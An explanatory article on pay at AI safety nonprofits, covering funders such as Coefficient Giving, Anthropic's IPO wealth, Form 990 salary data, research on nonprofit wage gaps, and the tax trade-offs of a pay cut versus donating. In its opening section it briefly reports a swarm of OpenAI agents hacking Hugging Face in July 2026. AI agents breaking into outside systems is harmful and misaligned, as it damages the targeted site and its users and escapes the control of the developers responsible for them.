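# Salaries and salary sacrifice at AI safety nonprofits

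## AI safety nonprofits, their funders and their pay

AI safety nonprofits are charities and similar bodies whose main work is reducing the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Some do technical research, while others test AI models for dangerous abilities, advise governments or train people who want to enter the field. Most rely on donations. They hire from much the same pool of people as frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models and pay far more. People have argued for most of a decade about how nonprofits in this position should set salaries.

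### The organisations and their funders

Redwood Research does technical research on how to keep AI systems under control even when they work against their developers. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). METR evaluates models and is best known for a graph of how long a task AI can complete on its own. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) does policy research. MATS pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact runs courses for newcomers.

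AI safety nonprofits get nearly all their money from philanthropy. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. 80,000 Hours' guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* cites an estimate that Coefficient supplied well over half of the field's funding through 2024. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, discloses in the guide that Coefficient is its main funder too. Smaller funders of AI safety include Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

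Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide where the money goes. Hazell expects them to direct $1 billion a year soon, which would average about $17 million to $33 million each. Grantmakers also shape what the nonprofits do. IAPS had thought about starting a fellowship in practical policy skills, but it went ahead only after Hazell, then at Coefficient, suggested the idea and made a grant for it. A director who wants to raise salaries may need to persuade only one or two grantmakers.

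### Earning to give and direct work

Many of the field's early donors and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways to help others most. Its members have long distinguished between earning to give and direct work. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Direct work means working on the problem oneself, for instance as a researcher at Redwood or an operations manager at MATS. Some people do both, such as a safety researcher at Anthropic who gives away company shares.

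Donors fund the salaries at AI safety nonprofits. Two engineers who each earn $400,000 at a technology company and donate a quarter of it can fund one researcher's $200,000 salary, leaving aside payroll taxes and office costs. If the researcher would do the same work for $150,000, the donors have $50,000 left for something else. But if the lower offer drives the researcher away, they may lose the work they meant to fund. An organisation with a $6 million payroll faces the same trade-off. It can employ 30 people at $200,000 or 40 people at $150,000, and which is better depends on who it would employ at each salary.

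Real grants are now much larger than a pair of engineers could manage. Smith reports that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. If all of it went on salaries of $200,000 a year, it would cover 180 person-years of work.

### From frugality to abundance

In the 2010s, parts of the movement took pride in frugality. In August 2017 the charity founder Joey Savoie published a post called *Setting our salary based on the world's average GDP per capita*. That average was roughly $11,000 that year at market exchange rates. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, includes the post in *Remuneration & salaries*, its list of writing about pay.

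Half of the twelve posts on that list date from April to September 2022, when new money had reached the movement and organisations were spending it more freely. George Rosenfeld's *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* was by far the most popular, with 562 points from readers against 34 for Savoie's. "Optics" here means how the spending looks to outsiders, and "epistemics" means whether easy money warps people's judgement. Ben Kuhn replied in May that the greater danger was grift, meaning people turning up for the money. James Özden's June post, *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations*, narrowed the complaint to salaries. These titles are good evidence of people's worries but not of what anyone earned. The worries were about the whole movement, of which AI safety was one part.

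The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the most famous practitioner of earning to give and one of effective altruism's leading backers. He was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. Funding became tighter, and in July 2023 a post called *Consider Earning Less* was well received on the forum. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, said effective altruists had learned from the collapse not to rely too heavily on any one funder. AI safety groups could hardly act on that lesson because Coefficient supplied most of their money.

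The squeeze on funding was brief. According to 80,000 Hours, donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts Coefficient's giving to all causes in 2025 at over $1 billion, up by more than half on the year before, so AI safety received perhaps two-fifths of the total. Smith reports that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. That looks like an underestimate, because Coefficient has also promised $1 billion for 2026 to the global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Together with the planned spending on AI safety, this would leave nothing for its work on farm animals.

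On November 30, 2026, Reid (2026) explained in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, are speeding up their spending, partly to build up projects that later donors can support. These commitments are for global health, but the expectation of new donors applies at least as strongly to AI safety, since many of those donors will be people who work in AI.

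Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and they began trading the next day at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out where charitable money might come from. The sums below use different share prices because the estimates were made on different days.

| Source of the money | Approximate size | What delays it or makes it uncertain |
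|---|---|---|
| The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has announced no timetable for giving it out |
| Shares that employees have pledged, plus the company's match | $23 billion plus $53 billion, at $95 a share | A ban on most sales and gifts for up to 180 days |
| The seven cofounders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | A ban on sales for up to 365 days, and no legal obligation to give |

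The middle row is so large because Anthropic matches its employees' pledges, adding three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. About half of the staff take part. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), but many cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. Even then, much of the money may first go into donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants to charities and have no annual payout requirement.

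No one knows how much of this will reach AI safety. In a widely read estimate, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe puts new giving from AI wealth at $37 billion a year or more, but that covers every cause, and charities that fight poverty or help animals are also preparing for a share. 80,000 Hours expects that even a small fraction would bring the field billions of dollars a year, since hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI care about AI safety.

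Funders currently say they are shorter of staff than of money. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told prospective recruits that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and that with one fewer hire that money would usually sit in an account for another year. He was recruiting and had reason to make the job sound important, but 80,000 Hours heard the same from other major funders. If they are right, one old reason for frugality is weaker, because a nonprofit that saves $50,000 on a salary does less good with the saving when its donors already have money waiting.

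The wealth could also shrink. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two sessions later. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely the frontier labs are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent relayed an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that established donors such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also have much of their wealth in AI, so the field's funders could all grow poorer at once. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) raises the concern that independent scrutiny of the labs now depends on the labs' own valuations.

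This matters for salaries because a raise must be paid every year, and few managers find it easy to cut pay afterwards. Nonprofits do have some protection, because frontier labs pay their staff partly in shares, so a crash would also make lab jobs less lucrative and nonprofit jobs easier to fill.

### What nonprofit staff earn

The broadest public evidence on pay comes from tax returns. Most US charities must file a public Form 990 each year, listing the pay of their officers, directors, trustees and key employees, and of their highest-paid other staff and contractors who received more than $100,000. When MATS reviewed its own salaries, Ryan Kidd, one of its leaders, collected these figures for many AI safety and effective altruism organisations from ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer database, covering 2019 to 2023. His compilation includes Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, but leaves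 out OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit.

Kidd found that, overall, these organisations pay well. In 2023 the most common level of declared pay was about $178,000. Kidd also found that organisations of similar size paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles, and gave Redwood and FAR.AI, another technical research group, as an example. Kidd guessed that the gaps mostly reflect how much funding each organisation had, and that inconsistent pay policies might also contribute. Start dates could also explain some of the gaps, because Form 990 reports what a person received over a calendar year, so someone who joined in July appears at about half their salary. Differences in experience between people with the same title could also contribute.

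The $178,000 figure probably overstates what a typical employee earned in 2023. Apart from officers and key employees, the form asks only for the five best-paid people, so an organisation with forty researchers on $130,000 may declare only a handful of them. Kidd thought that the missing staff below $100,000 made little difference to the yearly medians, because the declared salaries already follow a familiar shape, a hump with a long tail of high earners. But that shape would not show how many researchers were left out. The figure also mixes AI safety groups with funders and with charities that work on other causes.

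The age of the data biases the figures in the opposite direction. With extensions, a charity has more than ten months after its financial year ends to file, so public figures are always out of date, and Kidd's stop before the sharp growth in funding of 2025 and 2026. Most organisations outside the United States do not file. Some American staff are also missing because they are employed by a company attached to the charity. Kidd suspected that this was true of Open Philanthropy's best-paid staff.

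Job advertisements are more up to date, but they give a pay range rather than what anyone was paid. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, offers a base salary of $174,240 to $261,360, plus bonuses, in its advertisement *Senior Research Engineer, Olmo + Molmo*. Ai2 builds openly available models and is not a safety organisation, but it needs engineers with the same skills as technical safety groups, so its range is a fair indication of what a well-funded nonprofit offers them. The most common pay in Kidd's data for 2023 is near the bottom of that range. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) advertised short research residencies in London for experienced technical people moving into safety research, at a rate of £265,000 to £375,000 a year. Even the lower figure is well above the top of Ai2's base range.

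A nonprofit director writing a job offer at the end of 2026 thus has funders who struggle to spend their money fast enough and candidates who could earn far more at a lab. Some of them would accept much less than a lab would pay. The director has to decide whether to offer the market rate or less, and if less, by how much.

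## What counts as a market salary, and when lower pay is a sacrifice

In arguments about nonprofit pay, "market rate" can mean at least three things: what other nonprofits pay for the role, what private employers pay for it, or what the particular person could earn elsewhere (their outside option). People who use different meanings can agree on every fact about a salary and still disagree about whether it is high.

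Suppose a software engineer becomes a policy researcher at an AI safety nonprofit and earns $130,000. Other nonprofits pay policy researchers about $90,000, and consultancies and corporate policy departments pay about $135,000 for similar work. The engineer could also return to a technology company for $300,000 in total compensation, meaning salary plus bonus, shares and benefits. The nonprofit salary is then 44% above what other nonprofits pay, 4% below private pay for the role and 57% below what the engineer could earn at a technology company. A donor who compares the post with those at other charities would consider the employer generous, even though the engineer regards the salary as a pay cut of $170,000 a year.

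Pay at other nonprofits shows whether an organisation is out of line with its peers. Private-sector pay for the same role shows roughly what it would cost to hire someone who already does that work for a company. Only what an employee could earn elsewhere shows how much pay they give up, and this is the hardest of the three to observe because it depends on offers they may never have sought.

### The 2022 argument over "overpaid" jobs

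The 2022 forum post *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* (EA stands for effective altruism) started an exchange in which people switched between these meanings. The post cited an advertisement for an office manager in New York at $85,000 to $100,000, when the jobs site Glassdoor put typical pay for that role there at about $55,000. A critic replied that an office manager at Google makes $85,000, and that setting up a new office without a big local team is harder than running an existing one. Both compared the job with private employers, but the post used the average New York office and the critic used one of the richest companies in the world.

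The author and the critics also had different people in mind. The author was a recent graduate who saw friends in effective altruism earning more than equally able friends outside it, while the critics were thinking of programmers and consultants who had turned down much higher pay. One critic said that most people in the movement could earn more outside it, and the author agreed that this was true of some roles, such as technical AI safety research.

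Some of the disagreement was real. The author argued that well-funded organisations bid against each other for the same few people, and that their bids depend on how much good a candidate could do, which may have little to do with what anyone else would pay them. The post's examples of people the ordinary market undervalues include philosophers and academics with niche backgrounds. A philosopher whose best alternative is a $70,000 lectureship makes no financial sacrifice by taking $130,000 from an AI safety group, even if an engineer in the same group gives up $170,000.

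One commenter tried to clear up the confusion by listing eight ways to set a salary, from what the employee needs to what their work is worth to the organisation, and guessed that the resulting salaries could range from $40,000 to $400,000. The author suggested an anonymous survey asking staff which job offers they had accepted and the lowest pay they would have accepted. That would help a lot, although people may not know their lowest acceptable pay until they get a low offer.

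### Four explanations of a pay gap

Even a real gap between someone's salary and their outside option can have several explanations, and more than one can hold at once.

The gap may be a gift of labour: the engineer would like the extra $170,000 but leaves it with the nonprofit so that it can do more. One test is to offer the full $300,000 for the same work. An engineer who is making a gift would refuse the extra money or donate it. If the engineer would keep it, taking the job may still have been a sacrifice for the cause, but the low salary wasn't intended as a gift to the employer.

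Lower pay may be a compensating differential, a pay gap that exists because one job is more pleasant or meaningful than another. Adam Smith used the idea in 1776 to explain why actors and opera singers, whose work was then disreputable, earned so much. The best test is to compare several offers made to one person and see whether the more attractive jobs pay less.

The pay gap may also reflect lower productivity or different skills. A good engineer can be an average policy researcher, and people who work at nonprofits might earn less anywhere. Economists test this by tracking the pay of workers who move between nonprofits and companies.

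Finally, the outside option may be a job the person could not get or would not take. Some people overrate what they could get. Others could get a job at a frontier lab but would refuse it on principle, so the lab's salary is not what they would earn if the nonprofit had not hired them. To test for this, one can ask for a recent offer and ask what the person would do if the nonprofit closed next month.

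### Do nonprofits pay the same people less?

Economists have measured the nonprofit pay gap in the United States for decades, and better data have mostly lowered their estimates. Preston (1989), in *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World*, estimated that nonprofit managers and professionals earned about 20% less than their for-profit counterparts, and clerical and sales workers about 5% less. Hirsch, Macpherson and Preston (2017) explain in *Nonprofit Wages* that surveys at the time did not record who worked for a nonprofit, so Preston had to count everyone in an industry as a nonprofit worker if nonprofits employed at least two-thirds of its private workforce. Some of the gap may therefore have come from lower pay in those industries, at nonprofits and for-profits alike.

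*Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential?* (Leete, 2001) used the 1990 census answers of 4.1 million private-sector employees and found either no pay gap between nonprofit and for-profit workers across the whole economy or a slight advantage for nonprofit workers. Sizeable gaps remained within particular occupations and industries, some of which favoured nonprofit staff.

These studies compare different people, so they cannot rule out differences in skill. *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (Johnston and Johnston, 2020) followed individuals through Florida's tax records from 2003 to 2012. The records contained 92,429 moves from companies to nonprofits and 66,928 moves the other way. Nonprofit workers earned 5.5% less on average than for-profit workers. About 80% of that gap arose because people who worked at nonprofits tended to earn less wherever they worked. The same person earned only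 about 1% less at a nonprofit than at a company.

The loss varied widely around that average. At the 95th percentile of earnings it was 10%, while the lowest earners gained about 3%. Lawyers in legal aid lost 13%, but staff of social advocacy groups, which resemble AI policy organisations more closely, lost only 2%. The loss also changed with the economy, falling from 6.5% in 2005 to zero by 2008 and becoming a small premium after the financial crisis. DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2016) similarly found that California nonprofits pay less than companies and that the gap grows with skill.

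All of these gaps are far smaller than the engineer's 57%. One reason is that Johnston and Johnston could see only the moves that people made, which exclude engineers who looked at a nonprofit salary and stayed at a technology company. The results therefore probably understate how much a typical highly paid worker would lose by moving. Some gaps are much larger. Hirsch and colleagues cite the economist Robert Frank's observation that leading New York law firms once paid new lawyers $80,000 while the American Civil Liberties Union paid $25,000.

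Hirsch and colleagues also explain how the gap can be small even when many people love nonprofit work. Employers must pay enough to attract the last person they need to hire. If enthusiasts outnumber the jobs, nonprofits can fill every post at a discount. If there are too few enthusiasts, nonprofits must pay the full market salary to attract people who do not care about the mission, and under a common pay scale the enthusiasts get it too. They cite a 2015 study by Jones that fits this account. It found that nonprofits paid less in industries and places where they offered a small share of the jobs, but no less where they offered a large share.

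If this is right, an AI safety group can expect a discount on salaries for junior research jobs that attract hundreds of keen applicants, but not for security engineers if only a handful of good ones care about the cause. The forum author and the critics could then both be right about the market, but for different roles.

### What people will give up for work they value

In 1998 and 1999, the economist Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were looking for permanent research jobs. Sixty-six of them had received more than one research offer, for a total of 166 offers. Across the whole sample, employers that let scientists publish their findings paid about the same as employers that did not. But among offers made to the same biologist, the jobs that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less. This discount did not appear across the whole sample because employers that allow publishing also tend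 to attract more able scientists, who are paid more everywhere.

This is good evidence that a compensating differential exists, but weak evidence for its exact size. More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on the dozen or so that did not. The effect was smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern left out academic jobs. The finding also doesn't show that scientists are generous, because they enjoy publishing and gain a reputation from it. A biologist who takes the lower offer gets something in return, as does a safety researcher who leaves a lab partly to publish freely.

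In work published in 1996, Frank asked Cornell students how much extra pay they would want to work for an employer they found objectionable, such as a cigarette maker instead of a cancer charity. Many named large premiums. These answers were hypothetical, so Frank's data on actual pay are more persuasive. Nyborg (2014), in *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, describes how Frank combined Cornell graduates' salaries with their courses and grades, and with other people's ratings of how socially responsible their jobs were. Among graduates with similar records, those in jobs rated more responsible earned substantially less.

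*The price of morals* (Benedict, McClough and McClough, 2006) objected that recent graduates have had little time to weigh salary against conscience, and studied 440 business economists instead. Those at companies earned about $105,000 on average, 38% more than the $77,000 earned by those in a group labelled "nonprofit". After correcting for the kind of person who chooses each sector, the paper estimated a difference of almost 150%. It is hard to believe that economists give up that much for moral satisfaction, and half of the "nonprofit" group worked for the government. The paper is more useful for its warning that some people take morally satisfying jobs because they have few other options.

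Newer work supports Frank's basic finding but suggests that the motive may not always be altruistic. Nyborg reports that in Norwegian records of more than 100,000 full-time employees, firms with a reputation for social responsibility paid substantially less. Nearly all of that effect came from men's wages, and for women it was small or absent. Columbia Business School describes an experiment by Vanessa Burbano in which workers who learned about an employer's social responsibility asked for 44% less for the same job. Burbano found that even purely self-interested people preferred such employers. They may have asked for less because they expected an employer that treats outsiders well to treat them well too, in which case the lower pay would not be a sacrifice.

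Economists often call accepting lower pay "labour donation", whatever the reason for it, and Hirsch and colleagues use the phrase as another name for the compensating differential argument. But a worker who accepts less because the job is enjoyable isn't donating in the everyday sense. Pay that falls when the organisation needs money, while the job stays the same, would be better evidence of a gift. Temple University's *Do nonprofit CEOs donate labor* (2025) reports roughly this pattern. When US states raised their minimum wages and nonprofits' labour costs went up, many nonprofit chief executives took pay cuts, and the cuts were larger among those the researchers expected to believe more strongly in the cause. However, boards set executives' pay, so some of these executives may have accepted a cut they did not offer.

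### Forgone money and forgone welfare

Salary sacrifice means voluntarily accepting less pay than one could earn elsewhere. Someone who earns less than the private-sector rate for their role is not making a sacrifice if they could not get a private-sector job. A person paid well above what other nonprofits pay can still be making a large sacrifice if they could earn much more elsewhere. (In Britain and Australia, "salary sacrifice" also refers to an unrelated payroll tax arrangement.)

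The definition concerns money, and a person can give up money without becoming worse off. The forgone money is the pay of the best job the person would really take instead, minus the nonprofit salary. The forgone welfare is that amount minus whatever the nonprofit job is worth to the person for selfish reasons, such as more interesting work, shorter hours, likeable colleagues or status among friends. The four imaginary policy researchers below each earn $130,000. All figures are per year and before tax, and tax would have taken part of any higher salary.

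| Researcher | Best job they would really take instead | Extra personal value of the nonprofit job | Forgone money | Forgone welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $300,000 at a technology company | None | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| Ben | $300,000 at a technology company | $200,000 | $170,000 | None: Ben is $30,000 better off |
| Carla | $130,000 at a consultancy | None | None | None |
| Dev | $220,000 at a software firm | None | $90,000 | $90,000 |

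Suppose a frontier lab would pay Dev $500,000 a year, $280,000 more than the software firm, but Dev thinks the lab's work is dangerous and would never accept. Giving up that $280,000 may be admirable, but Dev would refuse the lab even if the nonprofit did not exist. So only the $90,000 difference between the software firm's salary and the nonprofit's is a sacrifice made for the nonprofit job.

If the satisfaction of helping others counts as a personal benefit, then nobody who freely takes a pay cut is making a sacrifice, because they must prefer the result. It makes more sense to count only what Ben would want from the job for his own sake. One test is whether he would still accept the pay cut if he learned that someone equally good would otherwise take the post. If so, he wants the job for himself. If he would instead go back to the technology company, the good he could do had made the pay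 cut worthwhile.

A donor has little direct reason to care whether Ana or Ben fills the post, because each does the same work for $130,000. The difference matters more when circumstances change. Ben would stay out of self-interest alone at any salary above $100,000, but he might leave if the work became dull or a lab offered equally interesting work. Ana takes a real loss every year, which might become too much for her if she had children. So a manager who wants to know which staff are likely to leave should ask what they like about the job as well as what they could earn elsewhere.

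Whether the difference matters morally depends on what is being judged. Ben's case has the better outcome, since the nonprofit gets the same work and nobody is worse off. Most people would say Ana deserves more praise, because she makes herself worse off to help others. If Ben believes his pay cut has fulfilled his duty to give to charity, his argument is weak because he would have chosen the job anyway, although he does have $170,000 a year less to give from.

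## Is taking less pay the same as donating the difference?

People who accept reduced pay at a nonprofit often regard the forgone money as an implicit donation to their employer. Suppose an AI safety nonprofit offers a researcher, Emma, $250,000. She could accept and give $75,000 back, or ask for a salary of $175,000 instead. Either way, the nonprofit spends $175,000, Emma has $175,000 before tax, and she does the same research. So if giving back $75,000 is a donation, asking for $75,000 less appears to be one too.

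The nonprofit must really have been willing to pay $250,000. If it would have stopped at $200,000, Emma has given up only $25,000. The argument also needs five premises:

1. Taxes do not change the sum.
2. Emma would give the money to her employer and not to a better cause.
3. The employer keeps the saving, and its main funder does not.
4. Emma would in fact donate the money if the nonprofit paid it to her.
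5. Emma loses nothing else by earning less.

*Passing Up Pay* (Kaufman, 2022) discusses this question most fully. Jeff Kaufman had just left Google for a nonprofit that works on detecting new pandemics. His pay fell from $634,000 in 2021 to a salary of $145,000, according to the pay history he publishes in *Money*. He and his wife, Julia, were giving away half their income, and he was as happy for either of their employers to keep a dollar as to donate it. He therefore asked whether they should earn less instead.

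### Taxes favour the pay cut

In Kaufman's example, the couple would earn $300,000 between them. If they donated $150,000, they would have $99,000 left after tax. They would have the same $99,000 if they earned $130,000 and donated nothing, and the government would receive $33,000 less, which is 22% of the donation. The US deduction for charitable gifts reduces federal income tax but not the payroll taxes that fund Social Security and Medicare. Kaufman also counted a 5% state tax on income before donations.

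Emma's case under the 2026 rules is less dramatic. We assume that she is single, pays no state income tax and has no other deductions. The income tax brackets come from the IRS (2025), the US tax authority. She can subtract either a standard deduction of $16,100 from her income or her actual deductions, which is called "itemising". The IRS's *Publication 505* describes two new limits for people who itemise. They can no longer deduct the first part of their gifts, up to 0.5% of their income, which is $1,250 for Emma. They also lose part of their deductions if their taxable income is above $640,600, but this does not affect Emma. An older ceiling on cash gifts, at 60% of income, does not affect her either.

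Donating part of a salary doesn't reduce the payroll tax on it. According to the IRS's *Topic no. 751, Social Security and Medicare withholding rates*, the worker and employer each pay 6.2% on the first $184,500 of salary and 1.45% on all of it. The worker pays another 0.9% on anything above $200,000.

| | Take $250,000 and give $75,000 back | Take $175,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction from taxable income | $73,750 | $16,100 |
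| Federal income tax | $34,898 | $30,734 |
| Emma's payroll tax | $15,514 | $13,388 |
| Left for Emma | $124,588 | $130,879 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $15,064 | $13,388 |
| Employer's cost after any gift | $190,064 | $188,388 |

Compared with the pay cut, donating leaves Emma $6,291 worse off and the nonprofit $1,676 worse off, a combined loss of $7,967. Nearly half of that comes from losing the standard deduction, which Emma would get without donating but must give up to itemise. Payroll tax accounts for most of the rest, and the new 0.5% floor for only $300. Emma should still itemise, because with the standard deduction she could deduct only $1,000 of her gift and would pay about $16,000 more in income tax.

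Emma loses only 11% of her gift because most of the $75,000 is above the Social Security limit. Workers on lower salaries lose a larger share. The last column of the table below compares a gift to another charity with a pay cut that leaves the worker the same take-home pay. It shows how much more good per dollar the other charity must do for the gift to be the better choice.

| Single worker's offer and gift | Extra tax from donating | Share of the gift | How much better another charity must be |
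|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000, gives $75,000 | $7,967 | 11% | 15% |
| The same, with at least $16,100 of other itemised deductions | $4,103 | 5% | 7% |
| The same, but the gift is not deductible | $24,373 | 32% | 50% |
| $150,000, gives $30,000 | $8,598 | 29% | 40% |
| $150,000, gives $15,000 | $5,655 | 38% | 55% |

So a worker who gives $30,000 out of $150,000 loses more to tax than Emma does on a gift two and a half times as large. The second row applies to people who itemise anyway, for instance because they have a large mortgage. The third applies when the recipient is a foreign charity or a political campaign. State income tax can widen all these gaps in states that give no tax relief for donations.

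In Britain, income tax makes little difference to the choice between taking a pay cut and donating the same amount. Under Gift Aid, charities reclaim basic-rate tax on donations. Some employers also let staff give from their pay before income tax, and the government's guide *Tax relief when you donate to a charity* puts the cost of giving £1 this way at 60p for a higher-rate taxpayer. But the *National Insurance Manual* from HMRC, the tax authority, confirms that National Insurance, a payroll tax, is still due on the full salary. At current rates, if someone on £80,000 gives £10,000 through payroll instead of taking a £10,000 pay cut, they pay £200 more in National Insurance and their employer pays £1,500 more.

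### Why Emma cannot just redirect her pay

Emma might prefer to keep her $250,000 salary and have the nonprofit send $75,000 of it directly to a charity she chooses. In the United States this does not avoid the tax. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 58-495* (1958) dealt with an industry whose workers each gave up five hours' pay for community causes. Although the employers paid the money directly to a charity, the IRS treated it as the workers' wages and required the employers to withhold income tax. Pay that an employer sends to a charity under an agreement with the worker counts as the worker's income, although unpaid work done directly for a charity does not.

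People who refuse pay altogether can avoid owing income tax on it. *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Giannini* (Stephens, 1942), a federal appeals court opinion, concerned A. P. Giannini, who was due 5% of the profits of the company he ran. During 1927 he told its directors that he would accept nothing more for that year and suggested that they do something worthwhile with the money. They gave about $1.36 million to the University of California for a foundation named after him. The court found that he owed no income tax on that money because he had refused it without directing where it should go. One judge agreed only reluctantly, saying that most of the evidence suggested Giannini controlled the money.

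Emma's safest course is to agree to a salary of $175,000 before she does the work and let the nonprofit decide what to do with the other $75,000. She can't deduct that $75,000, because US law allows no deduction for donated services, as The Tax Adviser's *Deducting Donated Services and Out-of-Pocket Expenses* explains.

### Is her employer the best place for the money?

In July 2023, ElliotJDavies asked people in donor-funded jobs to consider taking lower pay (*Consider Earning Less*, 2023). Good projects were going unfunded and some organisations were likely to lay people off, but salaries had not fallen. Davies argued that staff who did not know whose job was at risk would all choose a pay cut over layoffs, and promised to drop to "minimum wage" that October. Patrick Gruban, a reader in Germany, cut his salary for the rest of the year. He expected this to be worth several thousand euros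 more to his employer than a donation, because it also saved social security contributions.

Another reader, harfe, objected that most people in effective altruism probably do not work for the organisation where they think an extra dollar does the most good. They could take full pay and donate the difference to a better one, which might be more than twice as cost-effective. An advantage that large would outweigh every tax penalty in the table above. Jason replied that if the big funders allocate money well, an extra dollar should do about as much good at one funded organisation as at another. Taking less pay would then be the better choice because of the tax saving.

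Jason's point is persuasive for workers who have no firm view about where money does most good. But workers choose an employer mostly because it suits their skills. An engineer may be an excellent fit for a group that evaluates AI models and still think that a policy organisation, or a malaria charity, would make better use of $75,000. Kaufman gives this as a reason not to make pay cuts a norm in *Voluntary Salary Reduction* (2025), even after allowing for the tax advantage. He also warned in 2022 that people may overvalue the organisation they work for. A worker who chooses the pay cut should therefore be able to explain why an outsider with $75,000 to give should choose the same organisation.

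### Who keeps the saving?

Money given for one purpose frees other money, so the real beneficiary may be someone else. Suppose Coefficient fills whatever gap other donors leave in the budget of Emma's employer. Her pay cut lowers the nonprofit's costs by about $77,000, including payroll tax. Coefficient can then make its next grant that much smaller, so Emma has in effect donated to Coefficient. If Coefficient instead gives a fixed sum, the nonprofit keeps the saving and can spend it on something else. Many real cases are probably a mixture, in which the nonprofit keeps the saving until the funder reviews its budget at the grant's renewal.

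A commenter on Kaufman's 2022 post had stopped taking reduced pay at a well-funded effective altruist organisation mainly for this reason, and used the extra money to support individuals whom other funders might miss. That too came to seem less useful once other funders expanded their grants to individuals, but the commenter continued, guessing that at least a third of the benefit came from encouraging people and raising their ambitions.

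Kaufman was less troubled. He thought several large funders would be glad to support his and his wife's work, so a pay cut would leave those funders more money for other grants, which he generally liked. He also pointed out that a cash donation to one's employer frees the funder's money in the same way. Fungibility therefore doesn't favor donating to one's employer over accepting less pay, though it is a reason to consider giving to something that large funders overlook or cannot pay for. Another commenter suggested small political donations, since campaign finance law prevents a rich donor from making up the difference.

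In 2022, Kaufman could expect a dollar returned to a funder to pay for another good grant fairly soon. Coefficient now has money waiting to be spent, so Emma's $77,000 might not pay for another good grant soon. For a nonprofit that depends on Coefficient, this is probably a more serious problem with the equivalence argument than the tax rules are.

It also weakens Davies's argument from short AI timelines, the belief that extremely powerful AI is only a few years away. If that belief is right, work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is urgent, and lower salaries would let more people do it while it can still help. This assumes that the money saved on salaries pays for extra researchers. That was plausible in mid-2023, when good candidates could not get jobs for lack of funding, but it is doubtful where an organisation already has money for more staff than it can find.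 Short timelines are also a reason to give soon, but Emma could do that without a pay cut by donating part of her full salary every month.

A pay cut is less flexible than a donation in one respect. Jason compared it to a grant that the nonprofit can spend only on employing one person. If the nonprofit had to lay someone off, it might keep Emma because she is paid less and let go a somewhat more productive colleague on full pay.

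### Would she really donate it?

Kaufman had been giving away half his income, so he could be confident about what he would do with extra pay. Emma's employer cannot be that confident about everyone it hires. At $250,000 she costs the nonprofit about $77,000 more than at $175,000. If she gives away 10% of her salary, which is generous by ordinary standards, charities get $25,000 and Emma spends or saves most of the rest. The equivalence argument is about a worker who has already decided to give, so it does not show that a nonprofit could pay everyone $250,000 and expect them to donate the extra money.

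Even committed donors can end up keeping more than they meant to. In January 2025 Kaufman thought he and his wife were drawing down their savings to donate. When he checked, they were $9,000 richer after inflation than when he left Google, despite donating half of a much lower income. He asked his employer to cut his salary by $15,000, or about 10%. In August 2025 he raised the cut to $135,000 a year, because his salary had gone up and his wife's employer had stopped allowing voluntary reductions.

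A pay cut spares the worker from deciding again each year whether to give. But the worker may then feel entitled to give less elsewhere. Kaufman avoided this by not counting the $15,000, or the far larger drop in pay when he left Google, towards his goal of donating half his income.

### What else a pay cut costs

Lower pay can mean a lower state pension. Kaufman calculated that someone earning $150,000 who pays $19,000 a year in Social Security tax, including the employer's share, would receive $36,000 a year from age 67. Investing about $2,800 a year from age 22 would provide the same income if the investments earned 6% a year after inflation. That return is optimistic, but even with much lower returns the lost pension would be worth far less than the tax. Emma would lose very little, since only $9,500 of her $75,000 cut counts towards Social Security. An employer's contribution to a private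 pension may matter more. If the nonprofit adds 5% of salary, she loses $3,750 a year in contributions.

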